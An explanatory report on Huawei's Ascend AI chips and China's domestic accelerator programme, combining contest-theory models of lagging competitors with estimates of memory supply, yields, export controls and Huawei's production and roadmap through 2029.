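# Huawei Ascend and China's domestic AI chip programme: why a country that is behind spends more

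## Background: contests between unequal rivals, and what an AI chip needs

The Chinese technology company Huawei designs Ascend, a family of AI accelerators, which are chips for training and running AI models. Ascend leads a wider Chinese effort to do without accelerators from Nvidia, the dominant American supplier. Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and China makes fewer of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's strongest chip in 2026, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. China has responded by building more chips, joining thousands of them into single systems and telling buyers to use domestic hardware, although this makes each unit of computing more expensive.

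Contest theory, a branch of economics, gives a reason to expect a country that is behind to spend less. It studies competitions such as lobbying campaigns, lawsuits and patent races, in which every contestant loses what it spends, whether or not it wins. In the standard models, a laggard, meaning the contestant that pays more for each unit of useful effort, spends less than it would against an equal, and less still as its disadvantage grows. A laggard that spends more as its disadvantage grows is escalating, which needs another explanation. It may value winning very highly. Or its spending may have little to do with a rival, and could be insurance against losing foreign supply, ordinary industrial policy, or the only option the buyer has left.

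It is also debatable whether China and the United States are in a contest at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is far from evident that they are racing to superintelligence, since neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. That is a fair warning about superintelligence, but countries can also compete for more modest prizes, such as a share of the world market for AI or freedom from dependence on a foreign supplier.

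*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, defines a contest as a set of contenders, the efforts they make before anyone receives the prize, the prize itself, the cost of effort, and a "contest success function" that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. The chance of winning can also represent a share of the prize, which suits an industry that several countries can divide among themselves. The assumption that a loser forfeits its whole outlay fits China badly, because a data centre full of mediocre chips still serves paying customers. The models below are therefore a benchmark for what a laggard would do if only the contest mattered.

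### The lottery contest

In the simplest success function, a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, just as a raffle player's chance is her share of the tickets. The function belongs to a family that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, according to Corchón.

Suppose the prize is worth V to each of two contestants. The leader pays c₁ for a unit of effective effort and the laggard pays c₂, which is larger. If they buy e₁ and e₂ units, the laggard's expected gain is

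V·e₂/(e₁ + e₂) − c₂·e₂

and the leader's has the same form. Each contestant takes the other's effort as given and keeps adding to its own until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. For the laggard this happens where V·e₁/(e₁ + e₂)² = c₂, and for the leader where V·e₂/(e₁ + e₂)² = c₁. Dividing one condition by the other gives e₁/e₂ = c₂/c₁, or c₁·e₁ = c₂·e₂. So the two contestants spend the same amount of money, however unequal they are, and substituting back into either condition gives the amount:

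outlay of each = V·c₁·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)²

March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, state the same result in terms of ability (the inverse of unit cost) and credit it to a 1994 article by Kyung Hwan Baik.

When the rivals are equal, the formula gives spending of 0.25V each. If a unit of effort costs the laggard four times as much as the leader, each rival's spending falls to 4/25 of the prize, or 0.16V. The leader gets four times as much effort for the same money, so the laggard wins one time in five. The laggard's expected net gain is 0.04V, compared with 0.25V when the rivals are equal.

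The two sides cut back for different reasons. A yuan buys the laggard fewer tickets than before and so moves its chances less. The leader can hold comfortable odds for less money. The formula also has a consequence that bears directly on export controls, which raise the costs of a country already behind. When c₂ is above c₁, any further increase in c₂ lowers the laggard's outlay. (An increase in the leader's own cost has the reverse effect, and raises the leader's outlay until the two are level.)

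Even so, a laggard in a lottery with two contestants never gives up entirely, because its first few tickets always give it some chance of winning. A contestant can drop out completely only when there are at least three. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that, with three contestants, one drops out if its unit cost divided by the value it puts on the prize is greater than the sum of the other two's ratios.

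### The all-pay auction

In harsher contests, the highest effort wins outright. Economists call this an all-pay auction because losing bidders also forfeit their bids. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used it to explain why so few interest groups compete for political favours and why they spend so little relative to what is at stake. They argued that when contenders value the prize differently, those who place a low value on it tend to stay away. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out the model's full set of equilibria and listed research and development races among its uses.

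Their paper also connects valuations to costs. Dividing a contestant's payoff by its unit cost does not change its behaviour, so a contestant with unit cost c and a prize worth V acts exactly like one with a unit cost of one and a prize worth v = V/c. If the laggard's unit cost is four times the leader's, v₂ is a quarter of v₁.

No pair of fixed efforts is stable in such an auction. If one side committed to a fixed effort, the other would either slightly exceed it or spend nothing, and the first side would then want to change its effort. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random. The laggard never spends more than v₂, because above that it would lose money even if it were certain to win, so the leader has no reason to go higher either. The leader picks its effort between zero and v₂, with every level equally likely. The laggard stays out with probability (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, which is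 75% here, and otherwise picks from the same range as the leader. It wins half the time when it enters, so it wins one time in eight overall.

The laggard rarely enters the contest, but when it does, it spends half the value of the prize, V, on average. Counting the times it stays out, its average spending is 0.125V, compared with 0.5V when the rivals are evenly matched, and its expected net gain is zero.

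| Contest | Laggard's unit cost, relative to leader's | Laggard's average outlay | Laggard's effective effort, relative to parity | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 0.25V | 100% | 50% |
| Lottery | 4 | 0.16V | 16% | 20% |
| All-pay auction | 1 | 0.50V | 100% | 50% |
| All-pay auction | 4 | 0.125V | 6% | 12.5% |

The lottery and the auction are two ends of one scale. Baye and colleagues point out that if each rival's effort in the lottery is raised to some power, the lottery approaches the auction as that power grows. AI computing probably belongs nearer the lottery end, because a country with slightly less of it does not lose everything. But if a narrow lead in AI would decide the contest permanently, the contest is closer to an auction, where the laggard has the strongest case for holding back.

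### How well the discouragement effect holds

Economists call this tendency the discouragement effect, and for a long time they treated it as common knowledge. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that it has no robust basis in theory, at least in single-round contests. They show that whether inequality lowers total effort depends on the model and on how inequality enters it. In one of their examples, greater ability multiplies the effect of a contestant's own effort and reduces the effect of the rival's. If one side becomes a tenth more able, the efforts go from 1 each to about 1.10 and 0.91, so the total rises slightly.

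Their target is total effort, however, and the weaker side in that example still does less. The weaker side is the one that matters in the Chinese case. A more serious counterexample from the same paper is a contest in which both efforts rise with the strength of either contestant, so a stronger rival makes the laggard work harder. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), which studies darts players, also derives a case in which the weaker contestant raises its effort as its rival improves, up to a threshold, and cuts it after that. Laggards are discouraged in the most widely used models, but not in every contest.

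Laboratory evidence supports it fairly well. March and Sahm had 192 participants in Munich play the lottery contest over 30 rounds, first for a prize of 200 points and later for 1,000. In the unequal sessions, one player in each pair received two tickets for every point spent and the other received one. At that ratio, the formula implies that both should spend 11% less than equal players do. For the larger prize, the weak players spent 26.5% less, an average of 191 points compared with 260 among equals, while the strong players spent almost the same as equals. For the smaller prize, the weak players spent 10.4% less, and the strong players again spent almost the same as equals. March and Sahm suggest that favourites expect to win and spend extra to avoid disappointment. They also cite an experiment in which both sides spent less once the ratio reached four to one.

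A chip industry takes many years to build, and repeated contests seem to hurt whichever side is behind. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses a tug-of-war in which the prize goes to the side that gets far enough ahead in a series of battles. In this model, each win makes the next one easier, the side that is behind concedes ground, and total effort stays below the value of the prize however long the contest lasts.

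Research on AI races points in the other direction, though it measures risk-taking rather than spending. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose between a safe and an unsafe step in every round. The unsafe step moved them one and a half times as far but raised their risk of a setback at the end. Participants who had fallen behind chose it more often. This finding came from an exploratory analysis after the pre-registered hypotheses had failed. In the two fullest statistical models, the effect of race position was narrowly significant in one (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The unsafe step also brought a larger immediate reward. The design doesn't show whether participants who were behind would also have spent more.

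*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has much the same limitation. It models two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. For some parameter values, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is confident in its lead, while the laggard races because it sees a small window in which to overtake. Racing reduces safety in this model, but the model doesn't include a budget. It does show that a gap can tempt a laggard to race if the leader slows down, but Nvidia has shown no sign of slowing down.

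### Outlay, effective effort and the signs of escalation

Outlay is the money a contestant spends, and effective effort is the usable computing that money yields. Unequal contestants can spend the same amount and get different amounts of computing. In the lottery example, leader and laggard each spend 0.16V, but the leader gets four times as much usable computing. The laggard's outlay is about a third lower than at parity, while its effective effort is 84% lower. A laggard whose costs have quadrupled must quadruple its outlay to keep its effective effort unchanged.

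Chip counts understate Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia 5.9 million accelerators, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, units equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to twenty-six. Epoch AI judges that even this ratio understates the gap, because rated performance excludes software quality, and Nvidia's software is better.

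Escalation is a claim about outlay, and three observations would count as signs of it.

The lagging side's outlay should rise as its disadvantage grows. By at least one measure it is growing, as Epoch AI expects the on-paper gap between the two companies' best chips to widen from roughly 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. But Chinese spending could also rise because the prize has become more valuable to everybody, since outlay in both models is proportional to the prize's value, V. A larger prize would raise the leader's outlay too, so Chinese figures are hard to interpret without American ones for comparison.

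A second kind of evidence is a laggard choosing worse hardware when it could legally buy better. Lack of alternatives cannot explain that choice, but the laggard may still be insuring itself, since a government that expects to lose access to foreign chips may sensibly pay for a domestic supplier beforehand.

The remaining sign is haste. A company or ministry that brings a schedule forward usually has to accept lower yields, unfinished software or idle equipment. A contestant in a hurry will accept these problems, but so will a buyer whose stocks are about to run out. In the buyer's case, the earlier date reflects supply more than rivalry.

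### The parts of an accelerator, and who makes them in China

The causes of China's higher unit cost are easiest to see part by part. An accelerator does its arithmetic on one or more dies, single pieces of silicon that a factory prints by the dozen on a round wafer and then cuts apart. Defects fall on the wafer more or less at random, so some dies do not work. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger. A die's computing power depends on its size and on how densely the factory can pack its transistors.

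Huawei designs the Ascend dies, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, now manufactures them. But a teardown cited by Epoch AI found dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's, inside Huawei's best chip of 2025. Huawei had drawn on stockpiles of these dies, which *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls "die banks". This source could not last, because the United States had barred companies from using American technology to supply Huawei since May 2020, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

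SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns, so it reaches this density by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which is slow and costly. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its existing foreign equipment to the limit. Huawei has meanwhile tried to get other factories to make chips. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes a Huawei task force that spent two years helping SiEn, a little-known chipmaker. In that time SiEn built two more plants and began test production of chips several generations behind the leading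 edge.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the data for an AI chip's arithmetic. It is a vertical stack of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of very short links. HBM is the scarcest part of an Ascend chip. The main Chinese supplier is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), and a smaller one is Wuhan Xinxin (XMC).

It is only partly true, however, that CXMT makes Huawei's memory. The company produces conventional DRAM in quantity, but its progress in HBM has been slow. In 2024 the South China Morning Post cited a report that it had developed HBM samples with the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics. By August 2026 it was making HBM3E, an advanced type, in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters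 report that production would start within two months, although only 20% to 30% of the chips worked. At the South Korean company SK Hynix, about 70% work, so CXMT gets about 29% to 43% as many working chips from the same number of attempts. This is an example of the cost disadvantage in the lottery model.

It is unclear how much Chinese HBM went into Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI assumes in its model that CXMT and XMC supplied enough for about 240,000 chips. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing its source.

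Packaging joins dies and memory on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon dense with copper wiring. A fault at this stage can ruin every expensive component already in place. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* names JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and SJ Semiconductor as Chinese firms moving from routine packaging into the demanding kinds that AI chips need. Chinese packaging companies are expanding quickly. All About Industries' *China Prepares for the Next Chip Shortage* counts nearly ten large projects announced between May and July 2026, worth around 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion).

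A large AI model needs many accelerators at once, and they sit idle while they wait for one another's data. The network between them therefore limits how much of their rated performance is usable. The fastest network in a system links a limited set of chips, called the scale-up domain, and a slower network joins these sets together. Huawei designs its own networks, and Epoch AI considers networking the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

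Finally, programs reach the hardware through a layer of software. Nvidia's is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, which dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Like the chip itself, this layer affects effective effort. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a model can change realised performance more than tenfold on identical hardware.

### US export controls, October 2022 to December 2025

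US measures against Huawei itself date back to 2019. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates the decisive change to October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued controls aimed directly at the computing behind frontier AI. The United States added restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment in 2023 and more in 2024. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect. The United States partly loosened its policy in December 2025, when President Trump approved exports to China of the H200, an Nvidia accelerator of the same generation as the H100. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* associates that decision with $40–50 billion of demand. A further US rule followed in November 2026.

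## The Ascend 950: a chip designed around scarce memory

The memory controls of December 2024 meant that Huawei could not keep making the Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025. The chip relied on foreign companies for both its dies and its memory. In the teardown that Epoch AI cites, the dies came from TSMC and the high-bandwidth memory came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

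Huawei had acquired these parts in bulk. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, which reached Huawei in violation of export controls. Most of the memory was bought just before the new rules took effect. Washington announced them on 2 December 2024 but required full compliance only from 31 December, and Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM between those dates. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought the stockpile to 13 million stacks. A 910C takes eight stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB) each, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Buying before a known cut-off is a form of insurance, which explains these purchases without any need to assume competition with a rival.

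Huawei ran short of memory before it ran short of dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to have enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the simpler 910Bs, but only enough HBM to finish 805,000 chips in total. Huawei therefore needed a successor that SMIC could make in quantity and that used as little HBM as possible.

### Why the dies shrank

A 910C joins two dies of about 665 mm² each. The 950 also has two dies, but each is only about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since it expected to rely much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

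A simple model shows how much die size matters. Suppose that defects land at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, and that a single defect ruins a die. The chance that a die of area A escapes is then

yield = e^(−D·A)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, and assumes that 70% of its dies work. That corresponds to one defect per 384 mm² of silicon. At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of 35% for a 400 mm² die and 18% for a 665 mm² die.

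A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones, ignoring waste at the edge. About 19 of the larger dies would work, enough for nine two-die chips, compared with about 62 of the smaller ones, enough for 31. A chip made from the smaller dies contains 40% less silicon, but each wafer provides about twice as much working silicon.

These yields are illustrative, because SMIC does not publish its own and chipmakers can often switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest. With half as many defects, the smaller die would yield 59% and the larger one 42%, so the smaller die would provide only about 40% more working silicon per wafer. Shrinking the die therefore helps most when a company relies on a poor factory. Nvidia, which can use a good one, puts two dies of nearly the maximum printable size into each Blackwell chip.

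Huawei gave up some raw performance in exchange. In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (2025) says a system of 384 910Cs delivers 300 PFLOPS, or about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. (One PFLOPS is a quadrillion arithmetic operations a second.) The 910C reaches that speed with 16-bit numbers, while the 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and normally let a chip work twice as fast. Epoch AI's conversion accounts for this difference and puts the 910C at 0.79 H100-equivalents and the 950 at 0.51. By this measure, the new chip is about a third weaker.

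This measure slightly understates the 950's capabilities. The 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit format that the 910C does not natively support, and 2 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. Xu says it has 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips. Even so, Huawei's progress from one generation to the next came more from number formats and connections than from additional silicon.

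### One die, two kinds of memory

Huawei sells the same pair of dies in two versions. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0 and reads it at 1.6 terabytes a second (TB/s). The 950DT has 144 GB of a faster memory, HiZQ 2.0, and reads it at 4 TB/s. Xu assigns the 950PR to prefill, the stage in which a language model reads its input, and to recommendation systems. He assigns the 950DT to decode, the stage in which the model produces its output, and to training.

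The two stages use memory very differently. Suppose a chip holds 100 GB of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. During decode, in the simplest case, the chip has to read all of them again for each new token (a word or part of a word). The 950PR would take 62.5 milliseconds to read them, so it could give each user at most 16 tokens a second. The 950DT would take 25 milliseconds and could reach 40. Faster arithmetic would not raise either limit. In prefill, the whole input is already available, so the chip can read the weights once and use them for thousands of tokens at once. Arithmetic then takes most of the time, and slow memory causes much less delay.

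Huawei describes HiBL 1.0 as a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM and thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the slower and cheaper memory found in phones. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the dies for HBM, and the chip has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. In early 2026, CXMT was also making LPDDR in large quantities but had very little HBM to offer. This is good circumstantial evidence, but Huawei has disclosed too little about how the memory is made to settle the matter (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

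A prefill chip with slow memory can make sense even without a memory shortage. Xu presents the 950PR as a way for customers to spend less on hardware, and Nvidia, which faces no memory embargo, has a product with almost the same figures, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell (2 PFLOPS at 4 bits and 1.6 TB/s). Huawei's release schedule is better evidence of a shortage. Huawei scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth, by which time CXMT was supposed to have expanded its HBM production. Huawei also lists a 950DT with only 96 GB. Epoch AI infers that this version uses stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, which CXMT is more likely to be able to make.

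How the 950 compares with Nvidia's chips depends heavily on the task. Both versions have about half the H100's 8-bit arithmetic performance, and the 950DT roughly matches its memory bandwidth. The B300, a current Nvidia accelerator, reaches 13.5 PFLOPS at 4 bits, 6.75 times as much as either 950. Its memory bandwidth is 8 TB/s, twice the 950DT's and five times the 950PR's. The 950DT is therefore far behind the B300 in prefill and training, but much closer in decode, where memory bandwidth limits speed.

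### How many chips in 2026

Since memory limits production, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column below applies Epoch AI's conversion rates to the number of chips.

| Memory source | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
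| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

Huawei's total output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Chips with foreign memory that Huawei can no longer legally replace make up 43% of that total. Chinese HBM accounts for about 14% of Huawei's output, or half a percent of Nvidia's.

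The 910C figure involves the most guesswork. Epoch AI starts with the 13 million stockpiled stacks and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts about 7.6 million for the chips Huawei had already built, assuming that one in five failed in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. An estimate of smuggling in 2025 adds another 150,000. Epoch AI inferred this estimate from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls it highly speculative.

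Two earlier forecasts for 2026 look much lower. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They did not think Huawei could reach even 1 million chips without more foreign memory. The same month, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, said Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies. Those would make 700,000 finished chips, of which 600,000 would be 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 would be a new chip with four.

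The three estimates turn out to be fairly consistent once they count the same things. Bloomberg's report included no cheap prefill chip. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's total falls from 1.5 million to 750,000, close to Bloomberg's 700,000. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out around the end of 2025. Without the stockpile and the smuggled memory as well, Epoch AI's total falls to 240,000, just below their range. (This last agreement is partly built in, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis.)

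The main disagreement is therefore whether chips without HBM are worth counting. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models and for serving them at scale, yet half of the chips Epoch AI counts have such memory. Huawei can keep growing without HBM if the 950PR is useful for prefill, but a count of 1.5 million chips overstates its useful output if customers mostly need decode and training.

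Bloomberg's figures also rest on different evidence. They came from people familiar with Huawei's plans and included dies in inventory and Huawei's internal estimates of future yields. They therefore reflect what Huawei hoped to make, whereas a model based on memory estimates how much it could finish. Shipment data from the market research firm IDC offer a rough check on the totals for 2025. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China that year, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展*, and both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI had put Huawei's output at about 800,000. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in the same year.

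Huawei's statements from the autumn suggest that 1.5 million chips was too optimistic for 2026. Eric Xu told reporters that SuperPoDs built from the 950DT were still in testing and would ship in volume around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. He also said the volume of 950PRs on the market was not large. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's model slip into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output falls to about 1.18 million chips, equivalent to about 720,000 H100s, or roughly 3% of Nvidia's output. A shortfall in 950PRs would reduce it further.

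### Why Chinese memory alone is not enough

The stockpile can be used only once, so Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM and no substitute for it. It finds that output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though it assumes that CXMT grows very fast, from 5,000 HBM wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The estimate also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that XMC adds a tenth to the supply.

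The result follows from how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing it gets from each gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's usable HBM, relative to Huawei's Chinese supply | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's computing per GB of memory, relative to Huawei's | 2.7× | 9× |
| Nvidia's total computing, relative to Huawei's | about 200× | about 100× |

Between 2026 and 2028, the memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth, but the gap in computing per gigabyte more than triples, which cancels half of that gain. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make almost 100 million.

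The second ratio worsens because Huawei adds memory as fast as it adds arithmetic, while Nvidia adds arithmetic faster than memory. The 950DT has 144 GB for 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits, and its successor, the Ascend 960, should have the same proportion, with 288 GB for 2 PFLOPS. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the Rubin Ultra, the main Nvidia chip in its 2028 forecast, is 38 PFLOPS at 4 bits with 256 GB. At the same precision, that is about eleven times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as the 960.

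By 2028, then, better chips would help Huawei more than additional memory would. Huawei could copy Nvidia and put less memory beside each unit of computing, but this would require more logic dies, and SMIC's wafers might become the limit instead. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls implausible, Huawei smuggles in ten times its Chinese supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

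Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which decode needs most. Chinese HBM alone would give it 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Forecasts beyond 2028 are very rough. In an optimistic case for 2030, China's memory makers devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

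### SMIC's part in the shortage

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production by the end of 2025. They thought it had plenty of wafers despite its poor yields, which they blamed on an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies. A rough calculation supports them. At the illustrative yield of 62 working dies per wafer, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would need fewer than 3,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month that year, so the 950s would use about 5% of it.

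However, that capacity covers all of SMIC's processes of the 7-nanometre class and better, and the 950 needs the newest of them, N+3. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the same equipment. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in late September 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking capacity still fell short of fast-growing demand, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). The small supply of 950PRs fits his account better than SemiAnalysis's, because if that chip really contains no HBM, then dies, packaging or ordinary memory must also be scarce.

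Packaging is a plausible cause. Bloomberg's sources said the difficulty of joining two dies in one package partly explained the persistent shortage of 910Cs.

Time is another constraint. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC's production cycle takes eight months, so a wafer that enters the factory in May would yield finished chips the following January. A long cycle delays the response to new orders and ties up money in eight months' worth of unfinished wafers, though it does not reduce the number of chips a factory makes in a steady year. It also slows learning, since engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has improved the yield.

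Xu told reporters that Ascend supply fell far short of domestic demand, that Huawei was selling as many chips as it could make, and that he wanted suppliers to expand faster. Other reports support this account, though Huawei has an interest in describing its products as oversubscribed. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in late August that the older chip had sold out, and FT中文网's *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* described large orders from Chinese technology companies for the 950PR. Xu expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's perhaps later, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026).

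This complicates the test for escalation. In the contest models, each side chooses how much effort to buy at a known price. Chinese buyers in 2026 could not buy as many Ascend chips as they wanted, so sales were limited by what Huawei could make and are weak evidence of how much its customers were willing to spend. A rise in output from 800,000 chips to more than a million could result entirely from better yields and a new kind of memory. Orders, prices and investment in new factories are better evidence of the laggard's intentions.

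### The roadmap of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) puts the 960DT nine months ahead of the earlier plan and the 960PR three months ahead. The specifications below come from the 2025 roadmap, as Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* summarised it.

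| Chip | Date given in September 2025 | Date given in autumn 2026 | 8-bit PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | On sale | 1 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | In volume around the end of 2026 | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | DT: Q1 2027; PR: Q3 2027 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | Not announced | 2029 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

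An earlier launch date looks like haste, one of the signs of escalation. If both chips arrive as planned, Huawei will launch the 960DT, its new training chip, within about three months of shipping the 950DT in volume. But a launch date is little evidence of how many chips Huawei will ship. Huawei scheduled the 950PR for early 2026, and that autumn Xu still described its volume as not large.

The memory shortage also limits what Huawei can gain from the change. According to the published specifications, a 960 has twice the HBM and twice the computing power of the 144 GB version of the 950DT. Launching it early would therefore not increase the total computing power Huawei can get from a fixed supply of HBM. Customers would still benefit because training is easier on fewer, more powerful chips, and Huawei would need fewer packages for the same amount of computing.

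The change may also have a technical explanation. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both the 950 and the 960 on its N+3 process, so Huawei did not have to wait for a new process. If its designers finished early, the new date is weak evidence of urgency. The evidence would be stronger if Huawei accepted lower yields or unfinished software to meet the date, but nothing Wang or Xu said in September suggested that it did.

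The later chips will be harder to build without a better process. Huawei plans to double computing performance with the 960 and again with the 970. Epoch AI expects the 970 to use SMIC's next process, N+4, which fits only about 20% more transistors into each square millimetre. Most of the fourfold gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies bring back the yield problem that the 950 avoided, and in a larger package, one failed part puts a greater number of expensive parts at risk. In his 2025 speech, Xu conceded that mainland China would lag behind in manufacturing processes for "a relatively long time".

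### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan is to split a processor between two or more stacked layers of silicon, a design it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers can fit twice as many in the same area of the package. Huawei hopes that by 2031 its stacked chips will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, which SMIC has no prospect of running by then. Epoch AI expects the stacked chips to remain worse than a true 1.4-nanometre chip in power efficiency, yield and cost.

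Stacking can also make a chip faster. Some signals that would have to cross a flat chip can instead take a short vertical path to the other layer. A chip's slowest signal path limits its speed, so shortening these paths allows a higher speed or a lower voltage.

To supply its chips with enough data, Huawei also proposes placing memory directly above or below the logic and connecting the two across their whole surface. On a conventional AI chip, data enters and leaves through the edges of the die. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area and arithmetic but only doubles the length of its edges, so supplying enough data becomes harder. Stacking logic on logic makes this worse because it adds arithmetic without adding any edge.

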